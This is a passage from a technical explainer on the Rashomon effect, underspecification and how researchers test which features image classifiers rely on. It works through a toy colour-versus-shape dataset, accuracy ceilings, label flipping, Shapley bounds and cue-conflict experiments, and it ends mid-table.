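Which models belong to a Rashomon set also depends on the performance measures used. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, broadens the definition so that two models share a set only if they are close on every measure the developers have chosen. If the developers of the toy classifier also require high accuracy on red squares and on blue circles, labelled by shape, only the shape rule remains in the set.

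### The range of reliance among near-best models

Fisher and colleagues measure how much a model relies on a feature by scrambling it. They replace the feature's value in each example with the value from another example drawn at random, and leave everything else alone, including the label. The feature keeps its overall distribution but no longer carries any information about the label. If e_orig is the model's normal loss and e_switch its loss after the scrambling, then

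model reliance = e_switch / e_orig

A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles. The ratio is undefined for a classifier that makes no mistakes, because e_orig is then zero. Fisher and colleagues also allow the difference e_switch − e_orig, which works for such a classifier.

On the toy dataset, scrambling colour means repainting each figure in the colour of a randomly chosen picture. If the two classes are equally common, half the figures keep their colour. Under "red or circle", the circles all stay in class 1, but half the squares turn red and end up in the wrong class, so the error rate rises from 0 to 0.25. The four rules come out as follows:

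| What counts as class 1 | Reliance on colour | Reliance on shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0 |
| Circle | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red or circle | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Red and circle | 0.25 | 0.25 |

*Model class reliance* is the range from the smallest to the largest model reliance in the Rashomon set, written [MCR−, MCR+]. A low MCR+ means that no near-best model relies much on the feature. If MCR− is high, every near-best model relies on it, so high accuracy is good evidence that a particular model does too. For the four rules, the range is 0 to 0.5 for both colour and shape. It could not be wider, because half the pictures do not change and so no perfect rule's reliance can exceed 0.5. We therefore cannot tell from a classifier's 100% score how much it relies on either feature.

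We can also use MCR− to state more exactly the premise that only a classifier relying on the intended feature could be so accurate. The premise is that MCR− for that feature is above the value that means no reliance, which is not true for shape in the toy dataset.

Model reliance is a coarser measure than the change in a network's output. If the loss is the error rate, model reliance misses any change in output too small to alter the predicted label.

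Fisher and colleagues used the range to study COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants in US courts will reoffend. COMPAS is proprietary, so they could not inspect it. Using criminal records from Broward County, they estimated how much any model in a flexible class could rely on race and sex while still predicting the COMPAS scores fairly well. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. To reach this conclusion, they assumed that at least one accurate model in their class relies on those factors as much as COMPAS does.

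They left open how to calculate the range for neural networks. Researchers who study image classifiers usually train networks and examine the ones they get.

### A network that ignored the central object

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on only two pictures, one for each class. Each picture contained two redundant objects. The first had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the second had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The trained network classified both pictures correctly.

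Zhang and colleagues then made two pictures from each original, one with only the central objects and one with only the edge objects. The network still scored 100% on the edge objects, but only 50% on the central ones, which is what guessing would give. They conclude that the network relied on the edge objects and completely ignored the central ones.

The result shows that the network could classify the pictures from the edge objects alone but not from the central ones alone. The claim that it "completely ignored" the central objects goes slightly further than the evidence. With two test pictures, a score of 50% means that the network gave both the same label, which could happen even if the central object changed its scores slightly. The 100% accuracy was measured on the training pictures, so the experiment illustrates the Rashomon effect but doesn't measure how often it occurs. The edge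 objects may have been easier to learn because they differed in position as well as shape.

There are more possible bases for a decision than the four rules in the table, because one object can contain several redundant features. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network might recognise squares by their corners alone.

### Underspecification

Much of the interest in equally accurate networks goes back to 2020, when D'Amour, Heller and colleagues published *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

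Networks from the same underspecified training procedure can have different flaws, whereas every well-trained network should have the same flaw if the training data favour an unwanted feature outright. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that look cancerous. The marks may reflect information that is not in the picture, so the most accurate classifier for those data has to use them.

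Researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, varying only the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. The networks' average accuracy on the test pictures was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of those pictures, the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary pictures was at best a weak predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

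Thirty versions of a much larger network, pre-trained on another huge collection of images, showed the same pattern. Their accuracy on ImageNet averaged 86.2%, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the standard deviation rose to 1.9 points on pictures with very low contrast. The performance of ten networks trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina also varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

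These tests show that the networks behave differently, but not which features cause the difference. Two networks could rely on the same outlines and still differ in how well they detect those outlines in a pixelated picture.

D'Amour and colleagues also found that pairs of the ResNet-50 networks disagreed, on average, on about 16% of the ordinary ImageNet pictures. Two classifiers can disagree about a picture only if at least one of them is wrong, so the share of pictures on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. That limit is about 48% for two networks with 75.9% accuracy, but only 0.2% for two with 99.9% accuracy. On an easy task, two networks will therefore give almost identical predictions on the in-distribution test set even if they base their decisions on quite different features.

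In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) argues that the problem has grown as models have become more accurate, because the gains in accuracy came from larger and more flexible models, which can solve a task in more ways. He contrasts this with the hope that greater accuracy would reduce the problem, since a model that predicts nature well might have to copy how nature works.

### When more data helps

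Whether more training data narrows the range of good models depends on why there are several. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) lists limited samples and noise among the causes, but also unobserved variables, which can make it impossible to identify one correct model.

Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, trained several types of model on five datasets of medical, financial and similar records, and compared which variables mattered most to each model. With fewer than 128 training examples, these variables differed a great deal between models, but they gradually converged as the researchers added data. The study did not include neural networks or images.

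Adding more red circles and blue squares would not remove any of the four rules from the Rashomon set, because all four classify them correctly.

### One hundred networks at a time

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They distinguish three ways a task can have multiple solutions. *Solution-space multiplicity* is the number of near-best models. *Predictive multiplicity* occurs when those models give different answers for the same example. *Decision-basis multiplicity* occurs when they give the same answer but base it on different features.

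The researchers wanted to know which random step in training causes each kind. They trained ResNet-20, a small CNN, on two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten types of object) and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing). In some pools of 100 networks, only the starting weights differed. In others, only the order of the training pictures differed, or only the pattern of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. In the remaining pools, all three varied, as in ordinary training. The researchers repeated this with four batch sizes, for a total of 1,600 networks per dataset.

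A network counted as near-best if its test accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best network in its pool. The researchers tried tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of a pool | 85.7–86.8% | 92.7–93.1% |
| Standard deviation within a pool | 0.3–0.5 points | 0.2–0.3 points |
| Pictures on which at least two near-best networks disagree | Up to about 50% | Usually under 20% |

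The 50% in the last row means that for up to half of the CIFAR-10 test set, the predicted label can depend on which network from the pool one uses. A picture counts if even one network out of a hundred gives it a different label, so two typical networks need not disagree about half the pictures.

More near-best models did not necessarily mean more disagreement. The researchers also trained simpler, fully connected networks on three tabular datasets. Varying the starting weights generally produced the fewest near-best networks but the most disagreement among them.

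To study decision-basis multiplicity, Apicella and colleagues took pairs of near-best networks that gave the same label to the same picture and compared their attribution maps. They measured the overlap between the highest scores:

overlap = (number of values in the top k of both maps) / k

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the top 10% is about 307 values. If two maps share 200 of these, their overlap is about 65%. Two random rankings would overlap by 10% on average.

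Networks that began with the same weights and differed only in picture order or dropout generally had more similar maps. Overlap tended to be lower when the starting weights differed, whether alone or together with picture order and dropout. This pattern was broadly the same for four attribution methods and for cut-offs from the top 5% to the top 25%. It was clear on the tabular data but weaker on the images. The researchers suggest that CNNs may learn similar basic visual features whatever their starting weights, but they could not test this because the tabular and image experiments used different kinds of network.

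For the image datasets, networks within 0.1 points of the best accuracy had maps about as similar to one another as those of networks within 3 points. However, none of the pools was close to 100% accuracy, so the study does not show how much the maps would differ on an easy task.

### Different maps or different reliance?

Two networks may rely on the same features even if their maps overlap little. Maps based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, often look speckled. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that the speckle can arise when irrelevant features pass through the network's ReLU functions. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) treats it as unsettled whether the noise reflects real features that the network has learned or comes from the attribution method. If it comes from the method,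 two networks that base their decisions on the same features could have quite different top pixels.

Apicella and colleagues acknowledge that low overlap is not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms. They partly guard against noise by using the same methods on every pool, since noise that affected all maps equally would not produce a difference between pools. But the noise may depend on the weights. Networks that start from the same weights may end up with similar weights and therefore similar noise, which would raise the overlap between their maps even if the networks did not rely on more similar features. The occlusion results are harder to explain this way, because occlusion covers part of the picture and measures the change in output without using gradients.

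One could estimate how much noise affects the maps by making several for a single network, each from a slightly altered copy of the same image. If these maps overlapped no more than the maps of two different networks, the overlap figures would be poor evidence that the networks rely on different features.

Comparing larger regions may also help, since attribution maps change with the training seed. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* scores image regions and correlates those scores between models trained for different purposes. Most of these correlations were highly stable when the researchers retrained the models with new seeds. The broader pattern of important regions can therefore stay much the same even when the maps vary.

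Comparing maps can also miss a difference between two networks. On the toy dataset, a network that uses colour and one that uses shape may both have maps that highlight the figure, because its colour and shape occupy the same part of the picture. The maps could overlap heavily even though the two networks would classify every red square differently.

### Which solutions training reaches

The Rashomon set contains every near-best model in a class, including any that training would never find. So even if models in the set vary widely in how much they rely on a feature, trained networks may not. D'Amour et al. and Apicella et al. both note that retraining a network many times explores only part of the set.

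Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, found that different starting weights are not always enough to produce significantly different models. They therefore trained several networks together and added a penalty to the loss for each pair:

penalty = cos²(g₁, g₂)

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two networks' outputs with respect to the pixels. The penalty is 1 if the two networks respond to exactly the same small changes in the picture, and 0 if the directions of their gradients are at right angles. A second penalty discouraged the networks from meeting this demand through pixel changes that never occur in natural pictures.

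The networks learned predictive features that ordinarily trained networks had not used. In one test, three models gave the same answers to most questions about a set of photographs, but their attribution maps highlighted different visual features. Ordinary retraining can therefore make the range of features a classifier could rely on look narrower than it is.

Even if training reaches only a few of the possible solutions, high test accuracy doesn't show that it reached the intended one. The networks that Scimeca and colleagues trained from different starting weights consistently settled on colour. A hundred networks retrained on the red circles and blue squares might well all call a red square class 1.

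## When accuracy does prove that a feature is used

A network can classify the red circles and blue squares perfectly using either colour or shape, so a perfect score does not reveal which it uses. If shape alone were not enough for a high score, a high score would show that the network used colour.

The *accuracy ceiling without a feature*, p*, is the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach without access to that feature. A classifier whose expected accuracy p is above p* must rely on the feature. Suppose changing the feature while keeping the rest of the image fixed never changed the classifier's output. Then the output would depend only on the rest of the image, so p could not be above p*.

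On the original toy dataset, the ceiling is 100% without colour and 100% without shape, so no score can exceed either.

### Calculating the ceiling

Suppose the designers change the toy dataset so that colour still matches the class in every picture but shape matches it in only 80%. Without colour, a classifier can only go by whether the figure is a circle or a square, since size and position vary in the same way for both classes. In 1,000 pictures, it would face these numbers:

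| Figure | Class 1 | Class 2 | Correct with the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| Square | 100 | 400 | 400 |

The best rule that ignores colour assigns circles to class 1 and squares to class 2, and it is right 800 times out of 1,000. Without colour, the highest possible expected accuracy is therefore 80%, so a network with an expected accuracy of 99% must rely on colour.

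The same counting works for any data in which many examples look identical once the feature is gone. Huang and Yang (2026), in *SoK*, apply it to encrypted internet traffic, where a classifier has to infer, for example, which application produced a connection from the sizes and directions of its packets. They use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies within each class:

ceiling = (1/C) Σ_k max_c (n_kc / n_c)

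Here C is the number of classes, n_kc is the number of examples with label c in the k-th group of identical-looking examples, and n_c is the total number with label c. The table above gives ½ × (400/500 + 400/500) = 0.8.

On one traffic benchmark with 16 applications, the ceiling was 0.56. A higher score means the classifier had other information or one of the assumptions was wrong. In one published evaluation on this benchmark, a classifier scored 98.74%, although the accuracy ceiling appeared to be 46.38%. When Huang and Yang rebuilt the evaluation's set of examples, the ceiling rose to 90.38%, so most of the discrepancy came from comparing a score on one set of examples with a ceiling for another. They think numbers in the packet headers, which can identify individual connections, may explain the rest.

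Counting does not work for photographs because almost every one is unique. Each group would contain one picture, and the formula would give a ceiling of 100%. Researchers have to estimate the ceiling or build a dataset whose ceiling they know.

### How many predictions must change

The gap between p and p* also gives a minimum for how often the classifier's answer depends on the feature. Take a classifier f and replace the feature in every image with a value that carries no information about the label, for instance by repainting every figure grey. Call the classifier's answers on the repainted images g. Since g has no access to colour, its accuracy is at most p*. Wherever f is right and g is wrong, the prediction has changed, so

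share of predictions that change ≥ p − p*

With p = 0.99 and p* = 0.80, the minimum is only 19%. A network can therefore be almost perfectly accurate and provably rely on colour, yet still give the same answer for four in five pictures after the colour is removed.

One classifier this close to the minimum uses colour when a figure is red or blue and shape when it is grey. It scores 100%, and repainting every figure grey changes its answer only for the 20% of pictures in which colour and shape disagree. Testing this on a few red circles would show no change. Repainting the figures red or blue at random instead would change half the predictions.

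A lower ceiling gives a stronger result. Domeniconi and colleagues placed figures on *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds, and a network could classify at most about one in six of these pictures correctly without the figure. A network with 99% accuracy would therefore have to change its answer on at least 82% of the pictures if the figure were replaced with something uninformative.

Finding an uninformative replacement can be difficult. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe a task in which the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture. Blanking out the object doesn't hide the class, because the blank area is in the same place. Similarly, if the classes are circles and squares, cutting the shapes out along their outlines leaves round or square holes that reveal the class. However,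 the replacement doesn't have to look natural, because p* limits every classifier, including a network that does badly on unnatural pictures.

### Lowering the ceiling by flipping labels

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, show how to set a ceiling on the accuracy a classifier of natural photographs can reach without using an added feature. They keep each picture's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. They then alter the picture according to its new label, for instance by adding a watermark to every picture now in class 1. The watermark matches the new labels perfectly, while r limits how well the original content matches them.

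Suppose a classifier can work out the original label from the original content with probability a. It is right about the new label if it was right and the label stayed the same, or if it was wrong and the label flipped:

accuracy = ra + (1 − r)(1 − a)

As a function of a, this is a straight line, so it is highest at a = 1 or a = 0. Without the watermark, no classifier can therefore do better than

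p* = max(r, 1 − r)

When r is 0.2, the best strategy is to work out the original label and answer the opposite. When r is 0.5, the accuracy is 50% whatever a is. The true ceiling can be lower than max(r, 1 − r) because some pictures are hard to classify. For example, if r is 0.8 and nobody can tell two bird species apart more than 90% of the time, the ceiling is 74%. Researchers can still use 80% as the threshold without knowing how hard the original task is, because the higher number only makes the test stricter.

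The proof applies only to accuracy on new pictures. A network can memorise which training labels were flipped, so if test pictures leak into the training set, it can exceed p* without using the watermark.

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species from Flickr and trained ResNet-34 networks from random weights to distinguish pairs of similar species. They used five alterations: a watermark, a blurred periphery, a dimmed centre, a stripe with shifted colours and a stripe of random pixels. With r = 0.5 and the alteration applied only to class 1, 70 of 100 networks exceeded 95% test accuracy. Those networks had to be using the alteration, although none of the five attribution methods they tried highlighted it consistently.

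On a finite test set, a classifier can exceed the ceiling by luck. If it does not use the alteration, the probability that it gets at least a share p of N test pictures right is at most

Σ C(N, n) (p*)ⁿ (1 − p*)ᴺ⁻ⁿ, summed from n = ⌊pN⌋ to N

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n pictures out of N. The test sets had 200 pictures for each pair of species. If p* is 0.8, the probability of scoring 85% or more by luck is about 0.043, and the probability of scoring 90% or more is about 0.0001. A score of 85% might be convincing for a single network, but among a hundred networks that ignored the alteration, about four could be expected to reach it. With r = 0.5 and a score of 95%, luck is not a serious possibility.

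### The Shapley bound

Zhou and colleagues also calculate how much of the credit for a network's accuracy should go to the altered region. They use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Each player receives the average amount they add to the payoff across all the orders in which the players could join.

In this case the payoff is accuracy, and the two "players" are M, the altered region, and O, the rest of the picture. Let a(M) be the accuracy when only M is available, a(O) the accuracy when only O is available, and a(∅) the accuracy with neither. If M joins first, it adds a(M) − a(∅), and if it joins second, it adds a(M, O) − a(O). Its Shapley value is the average:

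v(M) = ½ [a(M) − a(∅) + a(M, O) − a(O)]

With two equally common classes, a(∅) is 0.5. The accuracy with both, a(M, O), is the network's ordinary accuracy p. Zhou and colleagues show that under their definitions a(M) is also p, and that for r of at least 0.5, a(O) is at most r. The two Shapley values add up to p − 0.5, so dividing v(M) by this total gives

M's share of the credit ≥ (2p − r − 0.5) / (2p − 1)

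When r is 0.5, the bound is 1 for any accuracy above 50%, so the altered region gets all the credit. When r is 0.8, the bound is 0.70 for a network with 100% accuracy and 0.69 for one with 99%.

That 69% is a Shapley share of the 49 points by which the network beats guessing, and at least 34 of those points go to the alteration. It doesn't conflict with the 19% for the same p and ceiling, which is the share of predictions that must change.

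The share also depends on an odd part of the definition of a(M). To simulate a network that sees only M, Zhou and colleagues take two pictures with the same M and compare the network's answer for one with the label of the other. Because the alteration always matches the label, both pictures have the same label, and the accuracy stays at p even if the network ignores M. They call this somewhat counterintuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable.

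The bound gives a strange result when r is 1. In the original toy dataset, where colour and shape both match the label perfectly, it gives colour at least half the credit for a perfect network, even if the network follows the rule "circle means class 1", which ignores colour. The Shapley share therefore measures both how informative a feature is and how much the network relies on it. For the same network, p − p* is zero, which correctly implies that its accuracy proves nothing about whether it uses colour.

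### When a missing mark is the reason

A network can base its answer on the absence of a feature. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, pictures in one class have a watermark at the top edge and pictures in the other have one at the bottom. A network could use only the top edge, choosing the first class if there is a watermark there and the second if there isn't. It would then classify pictures in the second class based on their empty top edge. An attribution map that highlights this edge would be correct, but a researcher who expected it to highlight the visible watermark would mark it as wrong.

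The ceiling is also misleading if researchers consider one edge at a time. Hiding either edge alone leaves the ceiling at 100%, because the other edge still reveals the class. Hiding both lowers it to max(r, 1 − r). Zhou and colleagues therefore combine every region that any of the alterations could change, whatever the picture's class, and their proof applies to this combined region. For example, if only one class has a watermark, the combined region for an unmarked picture includes the place where the watermark would have been.

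Information can also lie in a combination of regions. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) constructed an example in which a program had to decide how the second sentence in a pair related to the first. They put a code word in each sentence so that the two words together gave the answer but neither helped alone. An equivalent picture would have two dots, with class 1 if their colours match and class 2 if they differ. Hiding either dot lowers the highest possible accuracy to 50%, so a network with perfect accuracy must rely on both.

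### Which part of the feature, and what else

A score above the ceiling proves that a network relies on some part of the feature, but not which part. If the feature is the whole figure, the network might still recognise squares by their corners alone, a possibility that Zhang and colleagues raised. To prove that a network uses the sides of a square, researchers would need pictures that the network classifies more accurately than is possible from everything else in them, including the corners.

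Feng and colleagues found a similar problem in SNLI, a real collection of sentence pairs. A program given both sentences was right 88.28% of the time, and one given only the second was right 70.10% of the time. Giving the second program one more word, the last noun of the first sentence, raised its accuracy to 74.6%. That noun would usually be useless to a person, so some of the first program's advantage may come from superficial patterns rather than from understanding how the sentences are related.

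A score above the ceiling also doesn't rule out that the network uses other features. When r is 0.8, colour and shape disagree in only 20% of the pictures. A network with 95% accuracy could rely on both, following shape in a quarter of these pictures and colour in the rest.

A classifier with perfect accuracy can still use a second feature. Suppose a network calculates the score 3 × colour + shape, where red and circle each count as +1 and blue and square as −1, and chooses class 1 if the result is positive. Colour always outweighs shape, so the network is right every time. But if it converts the score s into a probability with a softmax over the two scores (s, 0), a red circle gets 0.98 for class 1 and a red square only 0.88, so the probability depends on shape even though the predicted class does not.

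The evidence is stronger when r is 0.5, because the original content then carries no information about the new label. Suppose everything outside the altered region of a test picture is replaced with the same parts of another test picture. The result is as typical of the dataset as the first picture and has the same correct label. The prediction can change only if the network is wrong about at least one of the two, so for a network with accuracy p, at most 2(1 − p) of predictions change, or 10% at 95% accuracy. This assumes that the region outside the alteration is independent of it, and it limits changes only in the predicted label, not in the probability the network assigns to that label.

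### Ceilings that researchers only estimate

If researchers cannot set the ceiling by flipping labels, they might train a second network on images without the feature and treat its accuracy as p*. This does not prove that the feature is used, because the proof needs an upper bound on the ceiling, and the second network gives only a lower bound, since a better network might score higher. For example, using only the second sentence of each SNLI pair, a simpler program reached 67.0% before Feng and colleagues reached 70.10%. Similarly, the patch-based network's score of close to 90% on closed and open outlines is only a minimum for what local clues can achieve.

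If a network restricted to certain features does well, those features contain a usable cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that this doesn't show that other models use it.

Statisticians have studied a closely related problem for decades. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) defines Bayes-optimal performance as the best value that any model could achieve on a task. The accuracy ceiling without a feature is the Bayes-optimal accuracy on images from which that feature is missing. For two classes, it is

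p* = average of max(η, 1 − η)

where η is the probability that an image belongs to class 1, given everything in it except the feature.

Researchers can estimate η by asking many people to label the same picture and taking the share who choose class 1. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this method can give a wrong answer. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, where about 50 people had labelled each test picture, the estimated minimum error rate was higher than the 0.05% error rate that a vision transformer achieved.

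Ushio and colleagues attribute this to a difference in labeling. The roughly 50 people labeled pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and often disagreed, whereas the dataset's original labels mostly reflected the full-size pictures. Anyone who treated the estimate as a true ceiling would have wrongly concluded that the transformer had access to extra information.

### Two benchmarks with a high ceiling

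Some researchers who test attribution methods have inferred that a network relies on a feature even when the network could have scored well without it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed birds on pictures of the sky and dogs on pictures of a bamboo forest, then trained a CNN to tell the animals apart. The network was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animals. The researchers took this as evidence that it had learned to associate the background with the class, and one of their two reference maps assigned all the relevance to the background.

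The 97% shows that the network can use the background, but not that it ignores the animal. A network that Zhou and colleagues trained on the same dataset was highly accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together. The toy network with the score 3 × colour + shape likewise correctly classifies a coloured blob with no clear shape, a grey circle and a red circle. A reference map for that network would be wrong if it gave no credit to shape.

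Accuracy on the complete pictures could not have shown whether the network uses the background. A bird looks different from a dog on any background, so a classifier that ignores the background could still reach close to 100%. Zhou and colleagues add that cutting a dog out of a picture leaves a hole with the outline of a dog. A map that highlights the background right up to this outline could mean that the network is using the animal's shape.

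Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of objects into ten kinds of scenes, with 1,000 pictures of each combination. Because every object appears equally often in every scene, a classifier that used only the scene could identify the object correctly just 10% of the time. Their object classifier was 91.1% accurate, which proves that it relied on the objects.

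Another part lacks this protection. Yang and Kim trained scene classifiers on pictures in which a dog appeared in some types of scene but not others. In one version, every bamboo forest contained a dog and no other scene did. They expected the dog to matter most to this classifier, but Zhou and colleagues object that the classifier could have recognised the bamboo forest from the scene alone.

However, Yang and Kim also tested this classifier with the dog removed, which lowered its accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. Zhou and colleagues reply that a network may fail on such pictures because they are unlike its training data. This is possible but not very convincing here. In the version where every type of scene contained a dog, pictures without one were just as unfamiliar, yet removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests only from 95% to 93%. So the first classifier probably did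 rely on the dog, though its accuracy on the original pictures could not have shown this.

Random labels would have solved the problem with the birds and dogs. If the researchers had assigned each bird and each dog to class 1 or class 2 at random, then put class 1 on the sky and class 2 on the bamboo forest, each background would have had an equal mix of birds and dogs. A network that ignored the background could then have reached only 50% accuracy on new pictures, so a network with 97% accuracy would have had to use the background.

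## Testing reliance by changing the image

Researchers need control over the training data to set an accuracy ceiling, and they often lack it once a classifier is finished. They can still change its input images and check whether the output changes. If a network was trained on red circles and blue squares, testing it on one red square is enough to tell whether it uses colour or shape.

Such tests take five main forms. Researchers who run them often call a feature a *cue*.

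| Test | On the toy dataset | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted test set | Colour half the circles and half the squares red, the rest blue | Accuracy once colour no longer predicts the class |
| Matched pair | Repaint one red circle blue | The change in output for that picture |
| Single-feature images | Show grey figures, or coloured blobs with no clear shape | Whether one feature is enough |
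| Cue conflict | Show only red squares and blue circles | Which feature wins when the two disagree |
| Gradual suppression | Fade the colours towards grey | How much accuracy falls as the feature weakens |

### Shifted test sets

A shifted test set can expose only rules that depend on the correlation it breaks. In the images of stars and moons used by Geirhos and colleagues, the moons were smaller than the stars. Moving the figures around exposes a network that uses location, but a network that counts white pixels would still do well because the moons are still smaller. Exposing that network requires images in which size varies at random.

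When a dataset has several shortcuts, accuracy can also depend on which of them fail together. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained ResNet-18 networks to tell cats from dogs after adding four features to the pictures: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95% of the time. The networks reached 99.2% accuracy on the in-distribution test set. Alavi then measured accuracy separately for each of the 16 ways the four features could agree or disagree with the label, and it was 0% in the worst case.

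A two-class network that gets every shifted image wrong is relying on features that point to the other class. Low accuracy on shifted images can also mean that the images are unfamiliar or harder, but that is unlikely here, because a network that could not distinguish the two classes would be right about half the time.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of an image and a copy in which only one feature differs. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure the effect of removing a cue q from an image x as

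Δ_q(x) = z_c(x) − z_c(x∖q)

where c is the class the network predicts for the original image, z_c is the score for that class before the softmax, and x∖q is the image without the cue.

The toy network's score is 3 × colour + shape, so a red circle scores 3 + 1 = 4. Changing only its shape, to a square, lowers the score by 2, to 2, while changing only its colour, to blue, lowers the score by 6, to −2.

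A class's score can fall without its predicted probability falling, because lowering every class's score by the same amount leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Alavi avoids this problem by measuring the change in the margin, which for two classes is the difference between their scores.

A harder problem is that an edit usually changes more than the intended feature. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, included a control for this when they tested reliance on backgrounds. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and fish, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one set, the new background came from a picture of the same class. In the other, it came from a picture of a random class. Both sets contain the marks of cutting and pasting, so the researchers compared them with each other:

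background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random-class backgrounds

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% with backgrounds swapped in from other pictures of the same class, and 76.3% with random backgrounds. The 6-point gap between the last two scores measures the network's reliance on the background. The other 14 points of the total drop come from something else about the edit. Across all the ImageNet networks in the study, the gap between same-class and random backgrounds was between 6 and 14 points.

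An average can also hide large effects on individual pictures. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a standard classifier predict the background's class.

### Images with a single feature

Instead of removing one feature, researchers can remove everything else. If they can separate the object from a known shortcut, they can test the classifier on each alone. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, subtract one accuracy from the other:

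foreground preference = A_foreground − A_shortcut

For the toy dataset, the foreground-only images are grey circles and squares, and the shortcut-only images are shapeless red and blue blobs. Assume that grey does not count as red and that a blob does not count as a circle. The four perfect rules then give these results, with the outcome of a cue-conflict test in the last column:

| What counts as class 1 | Accuracy on grey figures | Accuracy on coloured blobs | Foreground preference | Conflicts decided by shape |
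|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 50% | 100% | −50 points | 0% |
| Circle | 100% | 50% | +50 points | 100% |
| Red or circle | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Red and circle | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

The last two rules have the same foreground preference and conflict test result, although one works with either feature alone and the other needs both. Only the raw accuracies distinguish them, and Dembinsky and colleagues interpret the difference alongside these.

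High accuracy on images that show only one feature means that the feature is enough for the classifier, but not that the classifier needs it. The result also depends on whether researchers test an existing network or train a new one. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on backgrounds alone, and these reached about 40–50% accuracy on the nine classes. Guessing would give 11%, so the backgrounds contain information about the class. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures scored only 12–21% on backgrounds alone, so they could use little of that information.

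### The texture and shape dispute

Many researchers once assumed that CNNs recognise objects by combining edges into shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), first with images that kept only one kind of feature. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the difference was even larger on images reduced to edges. But such images look very different from photographs, so the networks might have failed because the images were unfamiliar.

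The researchers therefore made pictures in which two cues conflict. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. All four networks in the study had classified the source pictures correctly. People and networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories, and the researchers calculated

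shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where n_shape and n_texture are the numbers of answers that matched the shape and the texture. The formula leaves out answers that matched neither.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50's was 22.1%, and the highest of the four networks, AlexNet, reached 42.9%.

To find out whether the training data were responsible, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. They also tested networks that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Such a network had the right class among its top five predictions 70.0% of the time when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only 10.0% of the time on the repainted ones. Tiny patches therefore carry much information about ImageNet's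 labels, so a network has little need to learn whole outlines.

For several years, cue conflict was the standard way to measure this bias. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the test's images and procedure. The transferred textures also carried colour and pieces of outline. They filled the background as well as the object, so the texture's class took up more of the image than the shape's class. People answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have biased them towards shape.

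Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares, using a 3-by-3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. A filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals:

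| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
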